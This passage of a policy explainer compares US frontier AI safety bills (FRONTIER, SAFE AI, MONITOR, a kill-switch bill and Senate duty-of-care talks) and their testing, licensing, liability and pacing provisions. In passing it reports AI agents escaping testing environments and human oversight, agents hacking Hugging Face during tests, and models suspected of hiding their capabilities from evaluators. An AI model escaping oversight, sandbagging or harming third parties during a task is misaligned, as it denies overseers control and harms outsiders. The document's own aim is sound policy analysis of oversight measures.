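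An evaluator would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those for models that the developer uses only internally. It would report at least every six months and could choose to report more often. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask the evaluator to soften it before the government saw it.

The bill is not as clear as it should be about who pays the evaluator. It requires the developer to "retain" one, which normally means hiring and paying it. But the bill bans fees that depend on results only in its rules for the yearly audit. The Under Secretary would have to add a similar ban for evaluators through the conflict-of-interest rules that the bill calls for.

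The developer also picks its own evaluator from those with a licence. Very few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, so an evaluator might have only one or two clients and would depend heavily on each. The bill addresses this mainly through the threat of losing the licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if models that the evaluator verified turn out to fall short, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is a good incentive if somebody checks the evaluators' work. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check an evaluator's findings, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether evaluators remain independent.

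Lawsuits would add little pressure on evaluators. If a model that an evaluator had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the work, because a single claim could bankrupt a small testing firm. But this protection is broad enough to cover careless evaluators too.

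Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and championed this verification model, supports the bill. It wants its own idea to become law, though it says it accepts no donations from corporations, including frontier laboratories.

### What happens after a bad finding?

Suppose an evaluator reports on March 1 that a very large developer's safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate, and recommends changes. By March 15 the developer must describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about them. The evaluator then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31 the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes this opinion, and must publish a redacted copy of the original assessment.

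Those steps don't require the developer to make the changes. The penalties apply to a company that refuses access, misses a deadline or misleads the government. A company could apparently comply by explaining why it disagrees with its evaluator. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, but the phrase appears in a passage about licensing evaluators and may refer only to evaluators.

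Publicity would still put pressure on the company, and so would the state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports. They could act under ordinary state law if they found something unlawful.

The evaluator also has duties between reports. If new information undermines an earlier finding that a developer's safeguards were acceptable, the evaluator must file a supplemental report within seven days, and the developer must again respond. If the evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

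### The power to suspend a model

After a referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Trahan's revision gives the government power to block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues report, but the July text already included that power and laid out a procedure for using it.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer may ask for a hearing within the first ten days, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence but also decides the outcome. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

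These deadlines leave the government little time. If the developer asked for a hearing on day ten and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order. After that the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. Developers also have reason to object, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could lose a month and a half of work before a judge looked at the evidence.

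An order would also cover modified copies of the model and, by default, later models that the developer trained largely on the original model's outputs. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary could act on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk, defined much as in SB 53, need only be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, a model that might cause a disaster in several years' time already poses a "present" risk. A court might well require something more urgent, but the Secretary has more discretion under this wording than the word "imminent" suggests. The Secretary could not act on harms too small to count as catastrophic, and *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill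 for letting officials see many events but act only on large ones.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. LawAI had argued that Congress should urgently stop officials from using legally doubtful powers, designed for other purposes, against AI companies without due process. The new limit would help, but an official might still avoid it by giving another reason for blocking a model.

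### Why "least prescriptive"?

Hashim and colleagues, who welcome all three main federal bills, call FRONTIER the "least prescriptive" because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Under FRONTIER, a developer could release a model the day after an assessment found serious problems with it, unless the Secretary stepped in.

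The description is fair, except that the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for safety frameworks would be binding, and the July text sets no upper limit on how demanding they could be. Depending on how strict the official wants to be, they might require particular tests or security measures, or do little more than list the topics a framework must cover.

### Does it do too little?

Critics made this objection as soon as the June draft appeared. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. Some Democrats and advocacy groups thought it would fail to rein in AI companies, and Trahan answered them on the radio, according to WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026).

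The sponsors' best reply is that they changed the bill. A release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office quotes Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, who saw "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added" in the July text. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the draft, called the new bill the best proposal so far. In a statement on Capitol Releases, a sponsor said, "we took their criticisms seriously". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week, and argued in another release from Trahan's office that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

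All this answers the critics who wanted more disclosure. Neither the July text nor the revision sets a minimum level of safety, so it does much less for those who wanted one. In an essay for Transformer, Trahan argues to fellow Democrats that they cannot wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. That is a reason to pass a bill soon, but a supporter of a stricter bill could make the same argument.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the July text creates the Under Secretary who would run the system in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, on safety frameworks, on evaluators and on what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. The bill provides no money for the office beyond registration fees. The duty to hire an evaluator would start a year after the first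 suitable one gets a licence, but the bill sets no deadline for granting that licence. A slow or understaffed office could therefore postpone the bill's most important safeguard indefinitely, though this would not delay the emergency power.

### Does it burden developers?

Obernolte answers this objection by pointing to the tiers. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he said the bill focuses on the largest developers and gives them "clear rules of the road". Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares startups "unnecessary federal red tape".

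Franklin's claim is true of the expensive duties, but not quite all of them. The lowest tier has no revenue or spending test. The July text also counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a startup that adapted someone else's very large open model might count as a frontier developer and have to produce transparency and incident reports. The incident rules could also create a lot of trivial paperwork, because any unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as an incident, even by a curious employee who does nothing with them.

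The biggest companies would face two outside reviews, the yearly audit and the continuing assessment, which would sometimes cover the same documents. They can afford both, because a company in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Even if the two reviews together cost $30 million a year, they would add less than 1% to that spending. A long delay to a release would cost far more, but the bill does not make a developer wait for a favourable assessment. For a finished model, the main risk of such a delay would be an emergency order.

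## What would the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act add?

The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would let the federal government block a dangerous model's release as a matter of routine, while the FRONTIER Act would allow this only in emergencies. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, models would have to meet government safety standards, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improve. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing a model.

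Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats from California and Virginia, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. They released its text as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day as the main bill in what he called a major AI safety package, in an announcement also carried by Targeted News Service. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce both proposals in the new Congress in January, perhaps with different wording.

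### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act starts from the same duties as the state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency. Jacobs complains that companies currently "write their own rules".

The SAFE AI Act's larger change is to who tests the models. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave it to private independent verification organisations.

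A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for fees, so the developer can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. Government staff can also hold security clearances, which matters most for nuclear weapons, because an evaluator can't tell whether a model's answer about warhead design is dangerously accurate without knowing secrets that private testers rarely see. But government evaluators ultimately work for politicians. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to help one company or punish another would have some influence over the people testing both companies' models.

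California's AB 1, introduced five days after the SAFE draft, would also use embedded evaluators. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say their bill sets a minimum that states may exceed, so if both passed, a San Francisco developer might have federal and state evaluators on site asking for many of the same tests.

### Testing before a company uses its own model

AI companies often use a new model internally, to write code or run experiments, well before they release it to the public. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before this internal use as well as before release.

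Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked Senate leaders for this in a September letter. The groups cited whistleblower accounts from that summer and models that had escaped human oversight, some of which had committed what the groups called cybersecurity crimes. The signatories extended well beyond the usual AI safety groups and included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

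FRONTIER's evaluators would also see models that a company uses only internally, but they would need to report only every six months. If a company finished a model just after one report, its staff could use the model for most of the next six months before the government received an outside assessment.

Testing a model before internal use still leaves a gap, because evaluators have to run the model to test it, and it can cause harm while it runs. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule that took effect only when staff began using the model would not have applied in time. To prevent a similar incident, the government's standards would also have to cover how a company contains a model during the tests.

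The government would also need to define what counts as a new model. Training produces many intermediate versions, and a company might use several of them. Evaluators could not fully test every version, but if they tested only the final one, staff could spend months using an untested earlier version that was nearly as capable.

### Binding standards and the power to block

The SAFE AI Act would require the model itself to meet standards set by the government, whereas California and New York mainly check whether a company follows its own plan.

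A company's plan might promise "robust" safeguards against biological weapons and leave the company to decide what "robust" means. A standard could require that skilled testers get past the safeguards in no more than one of every 1,000 attempts. If they succeeded 30 times in 1,000 attempts, the model would fail, even if the company considered its safeguards robust.

Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could also block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If "unacceptably dangerous" means only that a model fails a standard, developers can predict the decision, but the Secretary can't act on a new danger that the standards don't cover. If the Secretary can also block a model that passes every standard, the law covers such dangers, but developers face much the same uncertainty as they did under the RAISE Act's original ban on "unreasonable" risk.

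The bill would create a separate emergency power to halt models, which Jacobs described as a targeted power to stop those that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This seems similar to FRONTIER's emergency power, though "serious" may cover harms well below FRONTIER's catastrophic threshold.

The sponsors also promised due process for developers and civil penalties for violations, but their November announcement gave no amounts. The amounts matter because a company might accept a small fine in order to release a model early. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, from a new model. FRONTIER's ordinary maximum is $1 million per violation per day, and some state attorneys general could enforce it alongside the federal government (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The penalty for one violation lasting a month would be up to $30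 million, less than 2% of the month's revenue.

### Who pays when a model does something nobody intended?

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against people other than the developer and the user.

An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee causes on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule doesn't cover AI models, because the law doesn't treat them as employees. So someone harmed by a model generally has to prove that a company was careless or sold a defective product, which is hard when even the developer can't explain why the model acted as it did.

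The new rule might help victims such as Hugging Face. If it requires no proof of carelessness, Hugging Face could recover its losses from a similar attack by showing that OpenAI's agents had caused them. By contrast, SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI favoured, would have made it harder for victims of the largest disasters to recover their losses.

The word "unintended" probably limits the rule to cases in which a model goes wrong by itself. If a terrorist builds a weapon using instructions from a model, the terrorist intends the attack, and the model has only provided information. Victims would then have to rely on ordinary law, so preventing deliberate misuse would depend mostly on the bill's standards.

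Liability also becomes weaker as the possible damage grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Suppose a company of that size releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most

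$$0.01 \times \$1.3\text{ trillion} = \$13\text{ billion}.$$

A company that cared only about its shareholders would spend far too little on preventing a disaster if it couldn't pay for all the damage. This problem doesn't arise with smaller harms, such as a hack that costs $50 million, because the company can pay in full. This is a good argument for having both liability and safety standards, as the SAFE AI Act does.

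### A speed limit on AI development

The draft's most ambitious provision is about pacing, or deliberately controlling how fast AI improves. CAISI could require a company to state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs it uses to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

A limit on capabilities addresses the danger most directly, but it is hard to obey because a developer can't know exactly how capable a model will be until after training. If the model exceeds the limit, the developer already has it and can only keep it switched off or restrict its use.

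Inputs, such as computing power or the number of AI agents doing research, are easier to limit in advance. But developers find ways to get more from the same inputs. If better methods made each operation three times as useful over a year, a company with the same computing power could train a model that would have needed three times as much a year earlier. CAISI would have to keep lowering the limit to hold progress steady.

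The draft's wording seems broad enough to allow a limit on the total computing power a company uses for research. A company could not get around such a limit by buying more computers to serve customers, as it might under the proportional caps in California's SB 27.

Hashim and colleagues conclude that the oversight provision would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, but the SAFE AI Act would let the government restrict the research itself.

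Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a government can ban self-improvement without a clear, enforceable definition. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, asks whether a coding agent that improves a company's training software would count, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids these questions, because CAISI could set a required level of human oversight for each activity without deciding which activities count as self-improvement.

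CAISI would still have to decide what makes oversight "meaningful". If AI agents proposed 1,000 changes to a training system every day and one engineer had to approve them all, the engineer would have about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, which is too little for close supervision. A useful rule might limit the number of changes per reviewer, or require a detailed review only for changes that affect how a model learns.

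Lorica sees more promise in making laboratories evaluate a model before they use it to develop the next one, though he asks who would set the criteria and make the decision. The SAFE AI Act would have the government do both.

A milder option is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop other AI systems. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits before other countries agree to any, so a strict limit might slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Monitoring avoids this risk, but it wouldn't slow AI development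 if the results were alarming.

### How would the MONITOR Act's licence work?

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval for each advanced model before releasing it. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. FRONTIER also involves licences, but for evaluators rather than models. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice of reviewing models into law.

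Schiff (2026) gave his reasons for regulating AI in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, nearly three months before he introduced the bill. He argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, and that voluntary commitments would not be enough for AI. He was especially interested in placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. He also wanted the law to make companies pace new developments safely, which is close to the aim of the SAFE AI Act's limits.

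How strict a licence is depends mostly on the grounds for refusing it, and above all on who must prove what. The Food and Drug Administration requires a drug company to show that a new drug is safe and effective, so weak evidence keeps the drug off the market. An AI licensing law could follow that model, or it could require officials to approve every application unless they find a serious danger, in which case weak evidence would favour the developer. Schiff doesn't choose between these approaches in the essay, and Hashim and colleagues mention the need for approval in their summary of the bill but don't give the test for granting it.

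The choice would matter a lot because today's tests are often inconclusive. Suppose evaluators can't get a model to help with a biological weapon, but they suspect it is hiding what it can do. The developer would probably be refused a licence if it had to prove the model safe, but would probably get one if officials had to prove the model dangerous.

A developer whose application was refused could normally challenge the decision in federal court. Unless Congress provided a different route, the general law on federal agencies would apply, and a judge would ask whether officials had considered the evidence and explained their decision reasonably. If they hadn't, the judge would usually send the application back for a new decision. This process could easily take a year, and competitors might release better models in the meantime. The developer would probably get its model to market sooner by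 fixing the problem and applying again.

The penalty for releasing a model without approval needs to outweigh the benefit of a head start on competitors. A court order to withdraw the model would also help, though it would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The main weakness of requiring a licence for release is that a company doesn't need one for a model it never releases. A company could use its most dangerous model for AI research for a year and sell only weaker models. This helps explain why Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills, even though only MONITOR has full licensing. However, Schiff's announcement says MONITOR would bring oversight to AI development, so the bill may place other duties on companies before release.

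### One dangerous model under three bills

Suppose all three systems are fully running in 2030. On March 1, a very large developer finishes training a model. It wants to give its own staff access on April 1 and the public access on June 1. In March, evaluators discover that the model can help a person with little training make a dangerous virus and that its safeguards are easy to get around.

Under FRONTIER's July text, the developer's private evaluator would report this to the government and the developer. The developer would have to respond within two weeks, but it could keep both dates while it argued with the evaluator. If the evaluator thought the danger was imminent, it would refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. If the Secretary didn't act, staff could use the model in April and the public in June.

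Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would find the problem before April 1. If the model failed a binding standard for internal use, the company would have to fix it before its staff could use it. The Secretary could also block the June release without declaring an emergency.

MONITOR's licence would not affect the April date, because nobody outside the company would be using the model yet. The June date would depend on approval. A private organisation would evaluate the model, and the regulator would presumably refuse a licence until the developer fixed the safeguards.

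| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | MONITOR Act (introduced December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | Private evaluator chosen by the developer | Government evaluators inside the company | Private verification organisation |
| When? | During continuing assessment, with reports at least every six months | Before internal use and again before release | Before release |
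| Who can stop it? | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | The new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| On what basis? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Failure to meet a standard, unacceptable danger or an emergency | Lack of approval |
| If officials take no decision | The developer may release the model | The model must still undergo testing and meet the standards | The developer may not release the model |
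| What can the developer do next? | Dispute the finding and release anyway; if suspended, fix the problem or ask for a hearing | Fix the model and have it tested again, or challenge the decision | Fix the model and apply again, or go to court |

The bills would differ even more if the evidence were unclear. Suppose two evaluators thought the model was dangerous and two disagreed. The Secretary would struggle to show an imminent catastrophe under FRONTIER, so the release would probably go ahead. Under SAFE, the result would depend on how precisely the standard was written. Under MONITOR, the regulator could wait for better evidence, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

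### Is 18 months too long to wait?

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues strongly support the bill but consider the 18-month delay its biggest problem.

If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, most of its duties would start on January 1, 2029. Hashim and colleagues describe some estimates that AI could begin training its own more powerful successors as soon as the summer of 2027. Those estimates may well be too early, but even at Epoch AI's assumed growth rate, the size of the largest training run would grow about tenfold in those 18 months.

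The best argument for the delay is that the government needs time to write the standards. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them, which often takes more than a year. Companies then need time to comply. If officials rushed and set a standard when no test could measure compliance with it, developers would challenge it in court and might win.

Emergency orders would fill part of the gap, but the Secretary can halt a dangerous model only after learning of it. Without evaluators inside the companies, the Secretary would have to rely on whistleblowers, state incident reports and whatever developers chose to share. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and those audits might provide some information sooner.

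The sponsors could also phase in the duties. Requirements to report incidents, protect model weights from theft and tell the government about each new internal model don't depend on new tests, and California and New York already have rules on some of these subjects. These requirements could take effect within a few months, and standards for a model's behaviour after the full 18. This change would resolve most of the objection with fairly little downside, and the sponsors have asked for comments on the draft.

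### Would licensing and liability end open-weight releases?

Critics of licensing and liability fear that no developer would dare to publish a model's weights under either bill.

A licence would be harder to get for an open model than for one that runs on the developer's own computers. A company that hosts its model can watch for suspicious requests, block users and repair its safeguards. Once people have an open model's weights, they can remove many safeguards with a little more training. Sensible evaluators would therefore test an open model with its safeguards removed, and it might fail even if it would pass as a hosted service. The regulator would also have to be more certain before licensing an open model, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies as it could later switch off a hosted model.

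Liability is a different problem because the developer of a free model has no income from most copies to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose 100,000 people use agents built on a model, and each agent has a one in 10,000 chance per year of doing $1 million of unintended damage to someone else. Together, the agents would cause about ten incidents and $10 million in damage a year. A company with 100,000 subscribers could cover this by charging each of them $100 more a year, but a developer that gave its weights away would have no subscribers to charge.

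These difficulties are real but limited. A compute threshold like SB 53's would exempt many open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The liability rule also seems to exclude deliberate misuse, one of the main fears of open-model developers during the fight over SB 1047. Congress could narrow the rule further by making whoever substantially retrains a model, or runs an agent built on it, responsible for any resulting harm. Wiener narrowed SB 1047's shutdown duty in a similar way.

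A regulator could also approve a model in stages. The developer would first offer it as a hosted service, and evaluators would study how people misused it. If nothing serious happened for six months, the developer could publish the weights. Open-source developers would dislike the wait, but they could still publish.

So the claim that these bills would end open-weight releases is too strong. They would probably prevent some releases of the most capable models, which is the right result when a model can help an amateur make a virus once its safeguards are gone. The harder cases are open models that are useful and probably safe, but whose developers can't afford lawyers or insurance. Losing those models would weaken competition with the largest companies. Schiff warned against laws that "lock in monopolies", so he has a good reason to address this in the MONITOR Act.

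A company in China could also publish a model's weights without an American licence, and people in the United States could download them. The risk from that model would remain, while American developers would face rules that their competitor could ignore. This makes strict rules less effective for models that foreign developers can already match. The objection is weaker when an American model is well ahead, because refusing a licence then keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation.

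### Does the government have enough people to do this?

CAISI's current appropriation is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). If each specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 50 people and no computing power. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would use all of it, leaving no staff to write standards or examine incidents.

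The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale. At the same cost per person, that would cover about 330 specialists. That seems enough to start with, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and AI companies could outbid the government for the best people.

Fees on AI developers could also pay for the work. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and decisions on new drugs became faster. The largest AI developers could easily afford something similar. Fees make a regulator partly dependent on the industry it regulates, so they should be the same whether or not a model passes.

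An advantage of FRONTIER and MONITOR is that they would need fewer government testers, because private evaluators would do the testing. MONITOR's regulator would still need enough experts to understand the evaluators' findings and decide whether to approve a model. Otherwise the evaluators would, in practice, decide which models are approved.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes a different division of work, in which CAISI develops testing methods and other officials handle licensing and enforcement. It points out that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate. Congress could give CAISI that authority, as the SAFE AI Act would. But CAISI now depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and they may share less with an agency that can limit their research. Their reluctance would matter less if government evaluators were already inside the companies.

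A bigger budget would not immediately end the shortage of good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist". The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would need many of the same methods.

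Biological risk shows why evaluations take time to develop. One way to measure it is to give two groups of beginners the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. Suppose 10% of beginners would succeed without the model and 20% would succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, a difference that large could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, evaluators would need about 200 people in each group. Recruiting and supervising 400 people for every new model would be slow and expensive, and the result would cover only one kind of task.

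Less reliable tests would pass more dangerous models and fail more safe ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models over several years and five of them are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones would stop four of the five, along with nine or ten safe models. More than two-thirds of the models it stopped would be safe. The test may still be worthwhile, because a mistaken refusal usually delays a model by a few months, while a mistaken approval could cause many deaths. But the number of mistaken refusals is a strong reason to give developers a quick second test, which would require even more evaluators.

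## What else has Congress considered, and why has no frontier safety bill passed?

Besides the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, members of Congress have proposed a federal testing programme, a mandatory off switch, an AI safety board and a general duty on developers to prevent catastrophes. None has become law. Senate leaders from both parties negotiated over the general duty in September 2026, but the talks stalled that month. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, and once used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but to enact a bill they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

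### Four other bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025 to set up a programme in the Department of Energy that would assess and monitor AI systems. The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. Developers would have to cooperate with the tests but would not have to pass them. Hawley calls an AI bill of his, apparently this one, "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

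A year later the two senators were still asking for a vote. In a letter to congressional leaders, they argued that AI agents' attacks on public websites had removed any lingering doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. If the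 bill's text matches its sponsors' summary, officials could act much earlier than under FRONTIER, whose emergency power requires an imminent risk. The House left for its autumn recess without acting on the bill.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, preferred a kill switch that companies would control. That would add little in the cases that matter most, because a company loses revenue when it shuts down a model and so may hesitate. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 16 that Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for his bill that day, which would let the Senate pass it without a recorded vote if no senator objected. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms.

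Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given the government access to models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it in September. Its champion, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One senator's objection is very little evidence of how many others would have voted for the bill. The 45 days would be enough for many automated tests, but hardly enough to recruit 400 people and run a biological risk study.

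### The talks on a duty of care

The most serious negotiations involved Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune (R-South Dakota), and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota). On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, but it was still the most likely route to a federal law that year.

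The senators never published a text, so the terms come from aides and lobbyists. Companies would have had a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could have asked developers for proof of reasonable care and sent government auditors to test their products.

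This duty of care would have been stricter than a transparency law in one way. Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan to run a single test for biological risks, runs it, and finds nothing. Every rival also runs a second test, which would have exposed a serious problem. The developer has kept its promise, so it has probably complied with California's SB 53. But it may have breached a duty of care, since a reasonable developer would have run the second test. The duty also becomes more demanding as the industry's methods improve, without Congress having to rewrite the law.

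The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what "reasonable" requires, and Rozen couldn't establish what the negotiators meant by it. In ordinary negligence law, judges and juries work this out over many years and accidents, which is a poor way to learn about risks when the first accident might kill thousands of people. Government standards could fill in the details, but then most of the argument would be about who writes them.

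Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, and companies to be able to challenge a block in federal court. They were still discussing how much power the government should have. If officials can block a model before going to court, the public is protected during the case, but the developer loses sales even if it eventually wins. If officials have to win in court first, the developer can keep selling the model in the meantime.

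*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) identifies who should test models as the main fight. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to check whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Cruz later said he would like a role for "independent judges", which suggests testers outside government, though not necessarily private companies.

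The bill would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as using a model to design weapons.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz told them "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session between the election and the new Congress.

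### What the administration does instead

While Congress argued, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top frontier models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

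But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. Congress did not design them for deciding whether a chatbot is safe, but they are still a powerful threat to a company that serves customers worldwide online. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, and this seems right, because a developer that knows the government can force a withdrawal has a strong reason to ask before it releases anything, even if asking is officially voluntary.

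An accord with AI companies followed in September, and the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has not set qualifications for these auditors or given the public a right to see their findings. Illinois's audit requirement is firmer because it is law.

These arrangements are weaker than a statute in that routine testing depends on companies' cooperation, but harsher in that the government can pull a model from the market without the hearing that FRONTIER would provide. Outsiders can't easily judge whether officials treat companies equally. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding details in early November. A company on good terms with the White House may prefer this system to a law, while one that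 isn't has good reason to want a judge involved.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and many of the company's usual allies were furious. Anthropic wanted a judge involved in blocking a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

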